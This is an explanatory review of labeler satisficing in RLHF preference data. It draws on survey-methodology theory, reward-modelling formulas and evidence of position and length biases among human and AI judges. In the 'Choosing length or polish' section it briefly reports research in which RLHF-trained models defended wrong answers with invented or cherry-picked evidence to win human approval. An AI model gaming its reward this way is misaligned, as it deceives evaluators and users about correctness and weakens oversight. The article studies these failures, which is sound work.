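# Labeler satisficing: do people answer the most informative preference questions worst?

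## What are labelers asked to do, and what could go wrong on hard questions?

Labeler satisficing happens when people who produce training data for AI systems give an answer that seems good enough instead of doing the work to find the best one. It matters for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a family of methods for training AI systems toward goals that nobody can write down as a formula, such as being helpful in conversation. In RLHF, a labeler compares two outputs of a system and says which is better. Engineers use many such comparisons to train a reward model, which scores outputs, and then train the system to produce outputs that score well.

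Survey researchers have found that people are more likely to answer carelessly when questions are hard. Algorithms that choose questions for labelers often select comparisons that look hard. This suggests that labelers may do their worst work on the comparisons that are most useful for training a reward model.

### From the labeler's screen to the reward model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), describes one comparison from PRISM, a public dataset of people's reactions to chatbots. The prompt was a question about who the South African president is. One model's answer was "Jacob Zuma". Another's was Cyril Ramaphosa, with a warning that political positions change and a suggestion to check a recent source. The labeler preferred the second answer. The training record contains only the prompt, the two answers and the labeler's choice.

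Labeling interfaces often collect more detail than training uses. In an early interface at Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, labelers graded the strength of their preference on an eight-point scale that didn't allow ties. The engineers still reduced the grades to a binary signal, as Lambert (2026) notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Other interfaces use a five-point scale with a tie in the middle. The preferred answer may also be incorrect, because when both answers are wrong, the labeler picks the less bad one.

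To turn these marks into scores, engineers need an assumption about how choices relate to quality. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A over B) = σ(β(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two outputs, meaning how good the labeler thinks they are. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at z = 0. The rationality parameter β measures how reliably choices follow reward differences. If β is 1 and A is better than B by one unit, the labeler picks A about 73% of the time, because σ(1) is about 0.73. If β is 0, the labeler picks each output half the time. Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Only differences between scores affect these probabilities, so adding ten to every score changes nothing.

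*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives a psychological explanation for the formula. The labeler perceives the value of each option with some random disturbance and chooses whichever looks better. Under this explanation, labelers always try, and they err only because their perception is noisy. For a given β, only a small gap in reward would make a comparison hard, but people find comparisons hard for other reasons too.

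Human labels are also expensive. Lambert puts a smaller contract with a data vendor at about $500,000. Many teams now use AI systems as judges instead, though the leading labs still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. Active learning tries to make better use of a limited budget by choosing which items to label. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (Gruber, Alber and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual loop. A team trains the model on the labels it has, uses a formula called the selection rule to pick new items from an unlabeled pool, gets labels for them, and repeats until the money runs out or the model is good enough. According to the paper, this loop traditionally assumes that every item has a single true label, that labelers never make mistakes, and that all items are equally hard to label. Labelers who satisfice on hard items would violate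 the last two assumptions.

### Satisficing

The word "satisficing" comes from the economist and political scientist Herbert Simon. Brown (2004), in *Consideration of the origin of Herbert Simon's theory of "satisficing" (1933‐1947)*, traces the idea to Simon's 1947 book *Administrative Behavior*. Economic theory at the time assumed an "economic man" who knows the relevant facts, has stable preferences and can calculate the best course of action. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon doubted that real people fit this description. People have limited information and ability to calculate, so they stop looking once they find an option that is good enough. For example, someone who needs a kettle may sensibly satisfice by buying the first adequate one.

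In 1991 the psychologist Jon Krosnick applied the idea to questionnaires. In weak satisficing, respondents go through every step of answering, but carelessly. In strong satisficing, they don't search their memory or form a judgment at all. A labeler who satisfices uses a shortcut, such as choosing the first option or the longer one.

(Papers on reward learning sometimes use the word in another sense. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a proof that connects the Bradley-Terry formula to a "satisficing" decision maker, one whose choices come within a set distance of the best on average. That result has nothing to do with effort.)

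### Errors, disagreements and missing preferences

A labeler who takes a shortcut may still choose the right answer, so satisficing is distinct from feedback error. A feedback error is a label that differs from the one the same labeler would give after full consideration, whether or not it matches the majority's or an expert's answer.

This holds even when labelers are asked to apply someone else's taste. In that case, their considered answer is their considered view of what the project's designers want. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) gives two examples from OpenAI. In one project, researchers defined the best summaries "according to our judgments". In another, researchers counted it against applicants if they agreed with the designers less than 75% of the time.

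Two careful people can prefer different answers. In an example from the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one user likes a detailed answer that another finds too verbose. Such disagreement seems to be common. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites a finding that labelers disagreed on more than 30% of the examples in two public preference datasets, and that pure error explained fewer than a quarter of those cases. Disagreement is therefore a poor measure of feedback error. It overstates error where tastes differ, and it misses errors that labelers share, such as when everyone picks the longer answer without reading.

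Telling error from honest disagreement takes extra work. *VariErr NLI* (2024) is a dataset of judgments about how one sentence bears on the truth of another. Its labelers explained every label they gave, then judged in a second round whether the labels were valid.

Sometimes a labeler has no considered answer to give. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a PRISM labeler who scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a friendly greeting in reply, 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Survey researchers call responses like these non-attitudes. The paper sorts 44 cases in which a labeler scored an identical exchange at least 15 points apart. It attributes 25 to the lack of any preference. Another 14 looked like preferences that the labeler had formed on the spot, as when one person gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye is a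 good role model. Four looked like confusion about the task. In one of these, a labeler gave a reply that merely repeated the prompt 47 on one occasion and 1 on another.

The 47 is a feedback error that closer reading would probably have prevented. No amount of care would settle the right score for a greeting. The role-model case is hard to classify under the definition, because a labeler who considered the reply fully might still judge it differently depending on which aspect came to mind. These counts cover only single-reply scores that were already inconsistent, so they don't show how often each of these happens in comparisons.

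### Three ways for a comparison to be hard

Some questions are hard because the options barely differ, like a choice between two tins of white paint in almost the same shade. A wrong choice matters little, since either tin would do. These near-identical pairs also fit the Bradley-Terry model well, because the gap in reward is tiny and the model predicts that each option will be chosen about half the time.

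A trade-off pair is hard because each option is clearly better in a different respect. Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, illustrate this with phone plans. Plan Y costs $10.95 a month plus $4.45 per gigabyte of data. It is easy to compare with a plan at $11 plus $3.45, because five cents more a month buys a much lower data rate. It is hard to compare with a plan at $32 plus $1.60, because the monthly fee is much higher but the data rate is much lower. For someone who uses 15 gigabytes a month, Plan Y costs $77.70, the easy alternative $62.75 and the hard one $56. The harder comparison therefore has the larger gap in value, the opposite of what the Bradley-Terry model would suggest.

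Shubatt and Yang also tested the idea in experiments where people chose between goods, between lotteries, and between payments at different dates. When a problem was repeated, people were 15 percentage points more likely to choose inconsistently at the highest level of trade-off difficulty than at the lowest. Closeness to indifference did not fully explain this. The choices were about money, not chatbot answers, but judging a more thorough answer against one that is easier to follow involves a similar kind of trade-off.

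Another source of difficulty is evaluation load, which is the reading, checking and expertise that a comparison requires, however large the true gap in quality. Suppose a labeler must compare two forty-page rental contracts, one of which makes the tenant pay for roof repairs. The choice is obvious once the labeler finds that clause, but finding it is hard. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, observe that long texts and dense technical content take more mental effort and tend to produce more labeling errors as a result. Even the South African question carries some load for a labeler who would have to look up the answer.

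A comparison can be hard in several of these ways at once, as with two long essays that turn out to be nearly the same. The type of difficulty matters because some errors do more harm than others. On near-identical pairs, the formula already predicts that labelers will be unreliable. On pairs with a trade-off or a heavy evaluation load, the gap may be wide, in which case the formula predicts that labelers will choose correctly, and a shortcut answer is misleading evidence about a difference that matters.

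### The hypothesis, and why it is hard to check

The suspicion about labelers breaks into two claims:

1. Shortcut answers become more common as comparisons get more difficult.
2. Informative comparisons tend to be difficult.

The first claim is that labelers satisfice in response to difficulty, which goes beyond saying that hard items produce more mistakes. Chew and colleagues treat labeling error as the sum of three parts, which come from the item, the labeler's lasting traits, and momentary states such as fatigue or distraction. If the claim is right, the item affects the labeler's momentary state, because someone who reads easy pairs attentively stops reading when a pair gets hard. A labeler might instead notice that a pair is difficult and slow down.

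The design of some algorithms directly supports the second claim. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, build theirs on the intuition that near-ties are the most ambiguous pairs and therefore informative to ask about. Kaufmann and colleagues criticise one popular selection rule for favouring pairs whose predicted answers are most random, because those are the hardest for a person to answer. But they also report that a rule based on information gain, the expected reduction in the learner's uncertainty about the reward from one answer, leads to easier questions. Comparisons can also be hard because they involve trade-offs or heavy reading, and whether informative pairs tend to be hard in these ways is a separate question.

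If both claims are true, labelers make more errors on more informative questions, and ordinary training would not show it. Liu and colleagues explain that in the standard pipeline, every comparison follows the same probability model. Lambert's version of the formula omits β, the parameter for labeler reliability, and so in effect sets it to 1 everywhere. More refined versions give each labeler a separate β, but most keep it constant across contexts, so a labeler counts as equally reliable on a one-line answer and on a page of legal reasoning.

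Using a single β can hide the problem. In the earlier example, careful labelers pick the better output 73% of the time when the gap is one unit. If that pair is tedious to read and labelers settle half of their answers by coin toss, they pick the better output only about 62% of the time. Careful labelers would produce the same figure on a pair with a gap of about 0.47. The reward model can therefore fit the data perfectly by learning the smaller gap, and nobody could detect the coin tosses from the answers to that pair alone.

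Knowing the true answers would expose labelers' shortcuts, but developers ask labelers because they have no formula for the truth. Researchers have estimated β with calibration questions for which they already knew the reward, but Kaufmann and colleagues consider this infeasible for most tasks. Asking the same person twice would also help expose shortcuts, at least those that give a different answer each time. However, Ghafouri and colleagues found few opportunities to check this in the widely used preference datasets, because the same labeler rarely sees the same output again.

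## Do hard survey questions produce shortcut answers?

The idea that people take more shortcuts as questions get harder comes from Krosnick's theory of survey answering. He and the sociologist Duane Alwin sketched the theory in 1987, and he set it out in full in *Response strategies for coping with the cognitive demands of attitude measures* (1991). Survey researchers have since run hundreds of relevant experiments, many of them on two-option questions, the survey format most like a preference comparison.

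### Krosnick's theory

*Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement* (Tourangeau and Rasinski, 1988) describes four steps in carefully answering a question about attitudes. Suppose an interviewer asks whether unemployment or crime is the more important problem facing the country. The respondent has to understand the question (important to whom?), recall relevant beliefs and feelings, form a judgment from them, and match that judgment to one of the options.

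A respondent who satisfices weakly settles for the first answer that seems acceptable. They might remember a factory that closed nearby and answer "unemployment" without considering crime. A respondent who satisfices strongly looks for a cue in the wording or picks arbitrarily. In *Question and Questionnaire Design*, Krosnick and Presser (2009) place both on a scale that runs from fully careful answering to strong satisficing.

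According to the theory, satisficing rises with the difficulty of the task and falls with the respondent's ability and motivation. A question can be difficult at any of the four steps, and an interviewer who reads too fast adds to the difficulty. Ability includes skill at complex thinking, but also practice at thinking about the topic and having made up one's mind beforehand. Motivation depends on things like how much people enjoy thinking, whether they care about the topic, whether they expect the survey to do any good, and how tired they are. Roberts, Gilbert and colleagues (2019), in *Satisficing in Surveys*, give Krosnick's formula for how the three combine:

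P(satisficing) = (a₁ × difficulty) / (a₂ × ability × a₃ × motivation)

The a's are weights. The formula is only a sketch, because its terms have no agreed units and the ratio can exceed 1. But it predicts that hard questions will increase satisficing most among people who are less able or less motivated. With every weight set to 1, doubling the difficulty from 1 to 2 raises the ratio from 1 to 2 for someone whose ability and motivation are both 1, but only from 0.25 to 0.5 for someone who scores 2 on both. A capable labeler who cares about the work might hardly satisfice at all.

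Organizational psychologists study much the same behavior under the name "insufficient effort responding". SIOP's *Insufficient Effort Responding to Psychological Assessments* (2025), a white paper from a professional society, applies the term to people who answer without following the instructions, reading the questions or thinking about their replies. That definition doesn't specify a cause, whereas Krosnick's theory predicts when people will stop trying.

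### How researchers detect shortcuts

Researchers can't observe effort directly, so they look for signs of shortcuts in the answers. The standard method for two-option questions is to reverse the order of the options for a random half of the respondents. The order should make no difference to people who judge the options on their merits.

The difference gives a rough measure of the satisficing rate s, the probability that a question gets a shortcut answer. Suppose that a share s of respondents pick whichever option comes last, and that a share p of the others prefer "unemployment". Then "unemployment" gets (1 − s)p + s of the answers when it comes last and (1 − s)p when it comes first, so the difference is s. But an order experiment can miss much of the shortcut-taking, because people who favor the first option partly cancel out those who favor the last, and people who choose at random add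 nothing to the difference.

Krosnick's theory also predicts which option should benefit from shortcut answers. People tend to look for reasons to accept the option they are considering. On a page or screen, they consider the first option first, which gives it the advantage. On the telephone, hearing the second option interrupts their thinking about the first, and the last option is freshest in their memory, so the last option should benefit.

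Each of the main shortcuts has its own test, and each test has a weakness.

| Shortcut | Form of satisficing | How researchers look for it | What can mislead them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the first acceptable option | Weak | Reverse the order of the options | Opposite habits cancel out |
| Agreeing with any statement | Weak | Compare with a version that spells out the alternatives | Some people and cultures are more inclined to agree |
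| Giving identical ratings down a list | Strong | Measure how much each person's ratings vary | The person may mean them |
| Saying "don't know" | Strong | Offer that answer to only half the respondents | It may be true |
| Choosing at random | Strong | Ask again and compare the answers | Opinions change |

Researchers have studied some of these shortcuts much more than others. Roberts and colleagues reviewed 141 articles published between 1987 and 2015 and found only two that looked for random choice. This is unfortunate for anyone training a reward model, because random answers are hard to distinguish from the answers people give when two responses are close in quality.

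### Two-option questions on the telephone

The largest body of evidence on two-option questions comes from *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally* (Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues, 2007). They pooled 548 experiments on answer order from 149 telephone surveys that the polling company Gallup ran between 1995 and 2000, with an average of 853 people per experiment. Most of the questions were about politics.

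An option gained 2.19 percentage points on average by coming last. About 19% of the experiments showed a statistically significant advantage for the last option, and under 2% showed one for the first. The direction fits the theory, but the effect is small. If position were the only shortcut and nobody favored the first option, about one respondent in 45 would be answering by position.

Order effects were larger for harder questions. Holbrook and colleagues scored each question's difficulty by averaging its number of sentences, words per sentence and letters per word, after rescaling each measure to run from 0 for the lowest value in the collection to 1 for the highest. A difference of 0.1 on this scale was associated with an order effect about 1.8 points larger, which nearly doubles the average effect. Effects were also 1.9 points larger when the options were full sentences instead of single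 words. They were perhaps 0.9 points smaller when one option negated the other, as in "friendly" or "not friendly", than when the options were two separate ideas, such as "trustworthy" or "dangerous", though this difference was only marginally significant.

Education also mattered, as Krosnick's formula implies. The average order effect was 2.9 points among people who hadn't finished high school, 2.6 among those who had, and 0.6 among those with at least some college. Difficult wording made a large difference to the two less educated groups and almost none to people who had been to college. Holbrook and colleagues describe this as the first support for the prediction that ability and difficulty interact. A labeling team of graduates would belong to the group that difficult wording hardly affected. But these were questions for the general public, and a dense legal argument may be as hard for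 a graduate as a wordy poll question is for someone who left school early.

The timing of thought also seems to matter. Some questions sound complete before the interviewer reads the options, as in "How do you feel about President Bill Clinton? Is he trustworthy or dangerous?" These had order effects 1.5 points smaller than questions beginning "Which of the following". Holbrook and colleagues attribute this to people starting to form an answer during the pause before the options, then listening for the one that matches. In recordings of 71 interviews, interviewers paused slightly longer after such an opening (0.38 seconds) than between two options (0.32 seconds).

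This study's great strength is that it measured difficulty from the wording, separately from the answers. However, the researchers didn't assign difficulty at random, so wordy questions may also be about more obscure subjects. Listeners may also favor the last option of a long question because they have forgotten the first, even if they are trying hard, which isn't a problem for labelers who can scroll back up.

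Indifference could also produce the pattern. Suppose everyone has the same slight bias toward the last option, worth 0.05 in a Bradley-Terry model with β set to 1. If people are indifferent between the options, moving one from first to last raises its share by σ(0.05) − σ(−0.05), or about 2.5 points. If they prefer that option by two units, the same move raises its share by only σ(2.05) − σ(1.95), or about 1 point. So if harder questions leave more people close to indifferent, order effects will grow even if nobody is trying less. A larger order effect is therefore weak evidence of satisficing, particularly for near-identical pairs.

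### Ratings, repetition and misleading consistency

People also take shortcuts when they can see the options. In the 1980 General Social Survey, a face-to-face American survey, interviewers handed about a third of the 1,468 respondents a card listing 13 qualities a child might have, such as honesty and good manners, and asked them to rate the importance of each. In *Satisficing*, Krosnick and Alwin (1987) found that almost 10% gave all 13 the same rating, and another 11% did so for all but one or two.

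More educated people varied their ratings more, though the correlation was modest (0.25). Parents varied theirs no more than people without children, which doesn't fit the theory well, because parents should care more about the topic. Since everyone answered the same question, the study can't show whether difficulty made any difference.

The identical ratings may also have been sincere, since a parent could think that all 13 qualities are extremely important. Reuning and Plutzer (2020), in *Valid vs. Invalid Straightlining*, give the example of a teenager who has never been bullied and truthfully answers "never" to every question about it. They also used simulated careful respondents to show that better questions can produce more identical answers. If several questions accurately measure the same thing, a careful person should answer them alike.

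Krosnick and Alwin did find signs that the identical ratings obscured patterns in what people valued. In earlier research that had people rank the qualities, those who valued obedience and conformity put less weight on independence. In the ratings this opposition almost disappeared, with a correlation of −0.12, but it strengthened to as much as −0.47 as Krosnick and Alwin removed the people who varied their ratings least. Part of that change is arithmetic, because anyone who rates everything alike necessarily rates the two sets of qualities alike. But the link between education and valuing independence also more than doubled, from 0.15 to 0.35, which is harder to explain arithmetically.

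Some order effects on screen are much larger than the Gallup average. In *Satisficing Response Behavior Across Time*, Kraemer, Silber and colleagues (2023) followed members of a German online panel through six surveys in 2020 and 2021, randomly assigning them to different versions of six questions. In the first survey, 78% of respondents said the state should be responsible for housing when that option came first, but only 50% did when it came last. Over the next five surveys, the gap ranged from 14 to 21 points. Each figure is based on about 270 people, so it could be off by about ten points. A question about whether most people can be trusted had a much smaller order effect, which was statistically significant in only one of the six surveys.

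Respondents also agreed too readily. When asked to agree or disagree, 23% endorsed the view that men are emotionally better suited to politics than women, compared with 8% when the question spelled out the alternatives.

On the housing question, an option was chosen more often when it came first, whereas in the Gallup surveys it was chosen more often when it came last. Krosnick's theory predicts this reversal between reading and listening, and a general preference for one position would be hard-pressed to explain it.

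The German results give less support to the rest of the theory. Kraemer and colleagues found no consistent change in satisficing over the six monthly surveys, though repeating the same questions should have changed it by making them either easier or more boring. In the last survey, people who had already answered the questions five times satisficed about as much as people seeing them for the first time. Education, scores on a short reasoning test, and how much people said they enjoyed thinking also made no detectable difference.

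The German result for education conflicts with Gallup's, but the German study was much smaller. Its main analysis used 3,304 answers from 552 people, while the Gallup experiments contain well over 400,000 answers. A modest effect of ability could easily go undetected in the German panel. The panel members were also experienced survey-takers, whose habits may have formed long before the study began.

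Neither study varied difficulty experimentally. Hamby and Taylor (2016), in *Survey Satisficing Inflates Reliability and Validity Measures*, came closer by randomly assigning university students and paid online workers to survey formats they expected to differ in difficulty. Difficulty and motivation both predicted satisficing. They had also expected ability to matter, but did not report that it had an effect.

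Their experiment also showed that satisficing can make data look better. People who satisficed in the first part of the study gave more internally consistent answers in the second part, meaning that their replies to questions about the same trait agreed more closely. This could happen because someone who ticks "agree" on every line is perfectly consistent. But discriminant validity, which is how well a questionnaire distinguishes between traits, got worse. A labeler who always picks the longer answer would likewise look reliable because their choices are consistent.

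### How well has the theory held up?

Roberts and colleagues reviewed 141 articles. Of the 78 that examined task difficulty, 58 found a statistically significant effect, as did 39 of the 64 that examined ability and 39 of the 57 that examined motivation. Some of these effects were the opposite of what satisficing theory predicts, and support for the theory depended heavily on which shortcut was studied. The table counts articles that reported at least one effect of difficulty, ability or motivation in the predicted direction, and articles that reported at least one in the opposite direction.

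| Shortcut | Articles | Effects as predicted | Effects opposite to prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favoring an option for its position | 33 | 22 | 6 |
| Saying "don't know" | 38 | 24 | 8 |
| Giving identical ratings | 37 | 15 | 12 |
| Agreeing | 24 | 8 | 6 |

The theory does best on position effects, which is encouraging for its use with comparisons, but barely better than chance on identical ratings and agreement. Journals prefer positive results, so the true record is probably weaker than these counts. There was less support for Krosnick's prediction that the three causes multiply each other's effects. Of the 64 articles that looked at more than one cause, and so could have tested for an interaction, half reported a significant one.

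A deeper problem is that "difficulty" covers many things. Twenty-three of the articles inferred it from how people took the survey, such as by telephone or online. Only ten compared simple judgments with complex ones, the contrast that matters most for labelers. Two reviewers reading the same article agreed only 73% of the time on whether it examined difficulty at all.

Loose definitions also invite circular reasoning. If a researcher calls a question difficult because many people answered "don't know", difficulty can't then explain those answers. Holbrook and colleagues avoided this by scoring the text of the questions, and Hamby and Taylor by assigning formats at random. But the theory is still easy to defend against contrary results. Roberts and colleagues noticed that when researchers found no effect, they usually concluded that nobody in their study was satisficing and did not question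 the theory.

The measures of ability and motivation are rough too. Studies of ability mostly rely on education. Studies of motivation mostly ask people how interested they are in the topic, according to *Personality and Survey Satisficing*, but someone can be interested in politics and still be tired of the survey. The causes may also not be separate, because a hard question can itself reduce motivation. *Far From Ordinary Questions*, a presidential address printed in *Public Opinion Quarterly*, notes that this effect has received little attention. It is arguably the most important one for labelers, who may start a shift motivated and lose that motivation while reading a series of long documents such as contracts.

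On balance, the evidence for a link between difficulty and shortcuts is stronger than the evidence for the rest of the theory. The link is clearest for position effects and wordy questions. It is much less certain for hard trade-offs, because so few researchers have tested it there.

### No effort, or no opinion?

The main rival to Krosnick's account dates from 1964, when the political scientist Philip Converse argued that many people give poor answers to survey questions because they have no opinion to report. His evidence came from Americans who answered the same political questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. If opinions drifted gradually, answers four years apart should have agreed less than answers two years apart. On one question, about the government's role in housing and electric power, they agreed about equally well, as one would expect if some people had fixed views and the rest were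 answering more or less at random. Converse called the random answers non-attitudes.

Zaller and Feldman (1992) proposed a view in between. In their view, most people have no settled position on most political issues but do have ideas about them, and answer from whichever ideas come to mind at the time. Their answers change between interviews because different ideas come to mind.

The two accounts imply different remedies. If Krosnick is right, people would answer better if they tried harder or the question were easier. If Converse is right, extra effort won't help people who have no opinion, and researchers would do better not to press them for one.

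Some evidence favors Krosnick. Holbrook and colleagues found that each earlier question added about 0.03 points to the order effect, or 1.5 points after fifty questions. Non-attitudes alone don't explain this increase, because someone with no opinion about tax policy lacks one at question 5 just as much as at question 50. The increase seems to occur only in long surveys, since it didn't appear in the 285 experiments that came after twenty or fewer questions.

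Question format also matters. Alwin and Krosnick, in *The Reliability of Survey Attitude Measurement*, studied 96 attitude questions from five surveys that interviewed the same people three times. Questions with more response options tended to get more reliable answers. If answers were unreliable only because people lacked opinions, the number of options shouldn't make much difference.

But the two explanations overlap a good deal. Roberts (2017), in *Cognitive style, attitude importance and response quality*, notes that weak attitudes are both more changeable and more easily swayed by how a question is asked, so a person with a faint opinion will look like a satisficer in an order experiment. In Krosnick's theory, having a ready-made judgment is part of ability, so having no opinion makes satisficing more likely. The answers alone often can't show which explanation applies. VanBeselaere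 (2004), in *The Shirking Model*, used "no opinion" replies as a sign of low effort, while admitting that some people might be unable to form an opinion however hard they tried.

The best explanation for labelers probably depends on why the comparison is hard. Two friendly greetings that differ by a word could easily produce non-attitudes, since there may be no preference to find. Zaller and Feldman's account seems to fit trade-off pairs, such as a thorough answer against a readable one, because the choice could depend on which quality the labeler happens to think of first. Krosnick's theory fits best when evaluating the responses takes a lot of effort. The labeler with the two rental contracts would have a clear preference after finding the clause about roof repairs, but might stop reading before reaching it.

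## Do people who judge AI outputs take shortcuts, and on which comparisons?

Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Position*, argue that labeling is a kind of survey and that the same theories should apply to it. In both, a person reads a prompt and picks from a fixed set of answers. Some questions are factual, such as whether a photo contains a bicycle, and some ask for an opinion, such as which of two replies is more helpful. A pollster uses the answers to estimate something like the share of adults who lack health insurance, while an engineer uses them to find patterns that predict labels for examples nobody has judged. Both still need people who represent the right population and who think before they answer.

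Some survey findings carry over to labeling. Survey respondents skim a list when they can tick everything that applies, and consider each item more fully when it has its own yes-or-no question. Eckman and colleagues describe a similar pattern in an experiment where labelers marked tweets as hate speech or offensive language. Labelers who got the two questions on separate screens flagged more tweets of both kinds than those who got them on one screen. That could partly reflect a habit of saying yes, but models trained on the separate-screen labels also performed better. In another study, labelers flagged fewer tweets as they went along, but the design couldn't show whether they were getting tired, learning the task, or comparing each tweet with worse ones they had already seen.

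### Where labeling differs from a survey

Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues note in *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback* that crowdworkers mostly label for the pay, whereas researchers who label data for their own model want the answers to be right. They cite evidence that people perform better when they care about the work itself.

Labeling is also more repetitive than answering a survey. A survey ends when the questions run out, but labelers judge hundreds of similar items and often decide for themselves when to stop. They get both practiced and bored, so their work could get better or worse. The order of the items may also matter more. In RLHF, the learner picks new comparisons as it goes, and if the later ones are harder, they reach labelers who are already tired. Survey researchers normally protect against this by shuffling the questions. Eckman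 and colleagues point out that random ordering is incompatible with active learning, which selects items to improve the model without considering the labelers' needs.

Labelers also mostly have to read the material in front of them, rather than search their memory as poll respondents do. This makes some comparisons easier than survey questions. It also changes the form strong satisficing takes, since a labeler does it by choosing without reading the answers instead of by skipping a memory search.

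Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues found no study that had measured response bias or fatigue in RLHF. Researchers have since published enough data for partial checks.

### Choosing by position

The simplest shortcut to look for is a preference for one position on the screen. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) introduced a dataset in which three to five labelers usually judged each pair of answers, on a scale from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better". Labelers could reject both answers but couldn't call a tie. On average, they preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. Of that 5.1-point gap, 3.7 points came from pairs where one response was rated only slightly better (18.5% for the second, 14.8% for the first).

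This seems to fit the hypothesis that labelers rely on position most when the choice is hardest, but Wang and colleagues suspect that stronger models may have written more of the second responses. The helpfulness scores fit that explanation, since the second response scored higher in 39.3% of pairs and the first in 33.9%. However, labelers saw both responses while scoring them, so position could have affected the scores too. A preference for the second response also goes against Krosnick's theory, which predicts that people reading from a screen will favor the first option, although someone who has just read two long answers may remember the second one better.

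AI judges show a similar pattern. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), GPT-4 compared answers from several pairs of chatbots. The order of the answers affected its judgments most when the two chatbots were about equally good, and hardly at all when one was much better. GPT-4 doesn't get bored or rush to finish, so this pattern can arise without any loss of effort.

Other checks found little position bias in people. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of human and AI evaluators in several languages, repeated a tenth of its comparisons with the answers swapped. People gave consistent verdicts more than 90% of the time. If each verdict came from a single labeler, people chose by position alone in at most a tenth of the pairs and guessed at random in at most about a fifth, since two random guesses agree half the time.

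*Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) reports that people preferred the second response almost exactly half the time in data with randomized positions, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 preferred it more than 60% of the time. The human figure is good evidence that people didn't favor either position if they saw the responses in the same random order as the models. If the researchers shuffled the responses after people judged them, the figure would be about half whether or not people favored a position.

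For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 people from the PRISM dataset and had them compare four chatbots side by side, in random positions. When GPT-4o played each person in the same experiment, it showed stronger position biases than the real people did. Position seems to be a minor shortcut for human labelers and a bigger problem for AI judges.

### Choosing length or polish

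Length is a more tempting cue. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews several collections of preference data and concludes that labelers tend to choose the longer response. The tendency may be slight, since *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found only a weak link between a response's length and its chance of being chosen. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of AI judges, human labelers favored longer responses especially often in Hindi. When Kirk and colleagues trained models on the PRISM preferences, the models became wordier and more flattering, even though the chatbots in the original data had instructions to stay under 50 words, partly to keep length from influencing the ratings.

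Choosing the longer answer isn't always a shortcut, because people often want the extra detail. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) makes this point about its own method for removing the effect of length, and notes that users sometimes explicitly ask for long answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes two methods that made reward models less sensitive to length but also less accurate overall. Both methods more than doubled the models' failures on prompts where labelers favor longer answers.

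*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, suggests that labelers may fall back on "longer is better" as a shortcut when they have trouble evaluating an answer, or are too tired or indifferent to try. This is Krosnick's theory applied to labelers. Testing it would require checking whether labelers favor length more on hard pairs than on easy ones where the extra detail is just as useful. The figures above pool easy and hard pairs, so they can't show whether this happens.

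Labelers sometimes seem to choose a longer answer even when it is less accurate. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) estimated how much each training example affects a model in order to find labels in a public Anthropic dataset that seemed to favor length. Four people, including two of the paper's authors, judged the 100 most suspicious pairs again without seeing the original labels. The answers the labelers had chosen often contained factual errors, while the rejected ones were relatively accurate. Because the pairs were selected for being suspicious, the result shows that such mistakes happen but not how common they are.

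Mistakes of this kind may become more common as models get more persuasive. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes research in which models trained with RLHF learned to defend wrong answers with invented or cherry-picked evidence. Human approval rose, but the answers became hardly any more correct. People may read every word of this evidence and still be convinced, so these errors needn't involve satisficing.

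Some shortcuts depend on the interface. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) hypothesizes that if one label requires extra work, such as answering a follow-up question or writing an explanation, labelers will choose the other more often. Survey respondents similarly learn to say "no" when "yes" leads to more questions. In a comparison, choosing either output usually takes the same time. But if an interface asked for a written reason only when a labeler reported a strong preference, it would encourage labelers to report weak ones. Wang and colleagues removed that incentive by asking for a reason every time, although experiments on choice blindness have found that people will readily justify choices they never made.

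### Handing the judgment to a chatbot

A labeler can avoid judging altogether by asking a chatbot. The best evidence on this concerns written answers. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026 for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* A hundred of them had collected free text from crowdworkers, most commonly to evaluate model outputs, and 44 of those 100 had noticed workers using chatbots. Many cases probably go unnoticed. Among researchers with more than five years of experience, 60% had noticed it, though they had also had more years in which to do so.

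Workers' reports suggest that chatbot use is common. Velutharambath and colleagues cite a study in which 34% of participants on Prolific, a platform that recruits people for paid research, said they used chatbots for open-ended questions, and an earlier estimate that 30–40% of crowdworkers did so when producing text. Of the 155 researchers surveyed about the practice, nine admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey.

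These figures don't transfer directly to comparisons. Clicking on an answer is much less work than writing a paragraph, so a labeler has little reason to use a chatbot on an easy pair. The temptation should be greatest when a pair takes a lot of work to evaluate. Reading two forty-page rental contracts could take an hour, while pasting them into a chatbot takes a few seconds. If labelers do this, chatbot use will be concentrated on hard comparisons, as the hypothesis predicts, but a survey about free text can't show whether they do.

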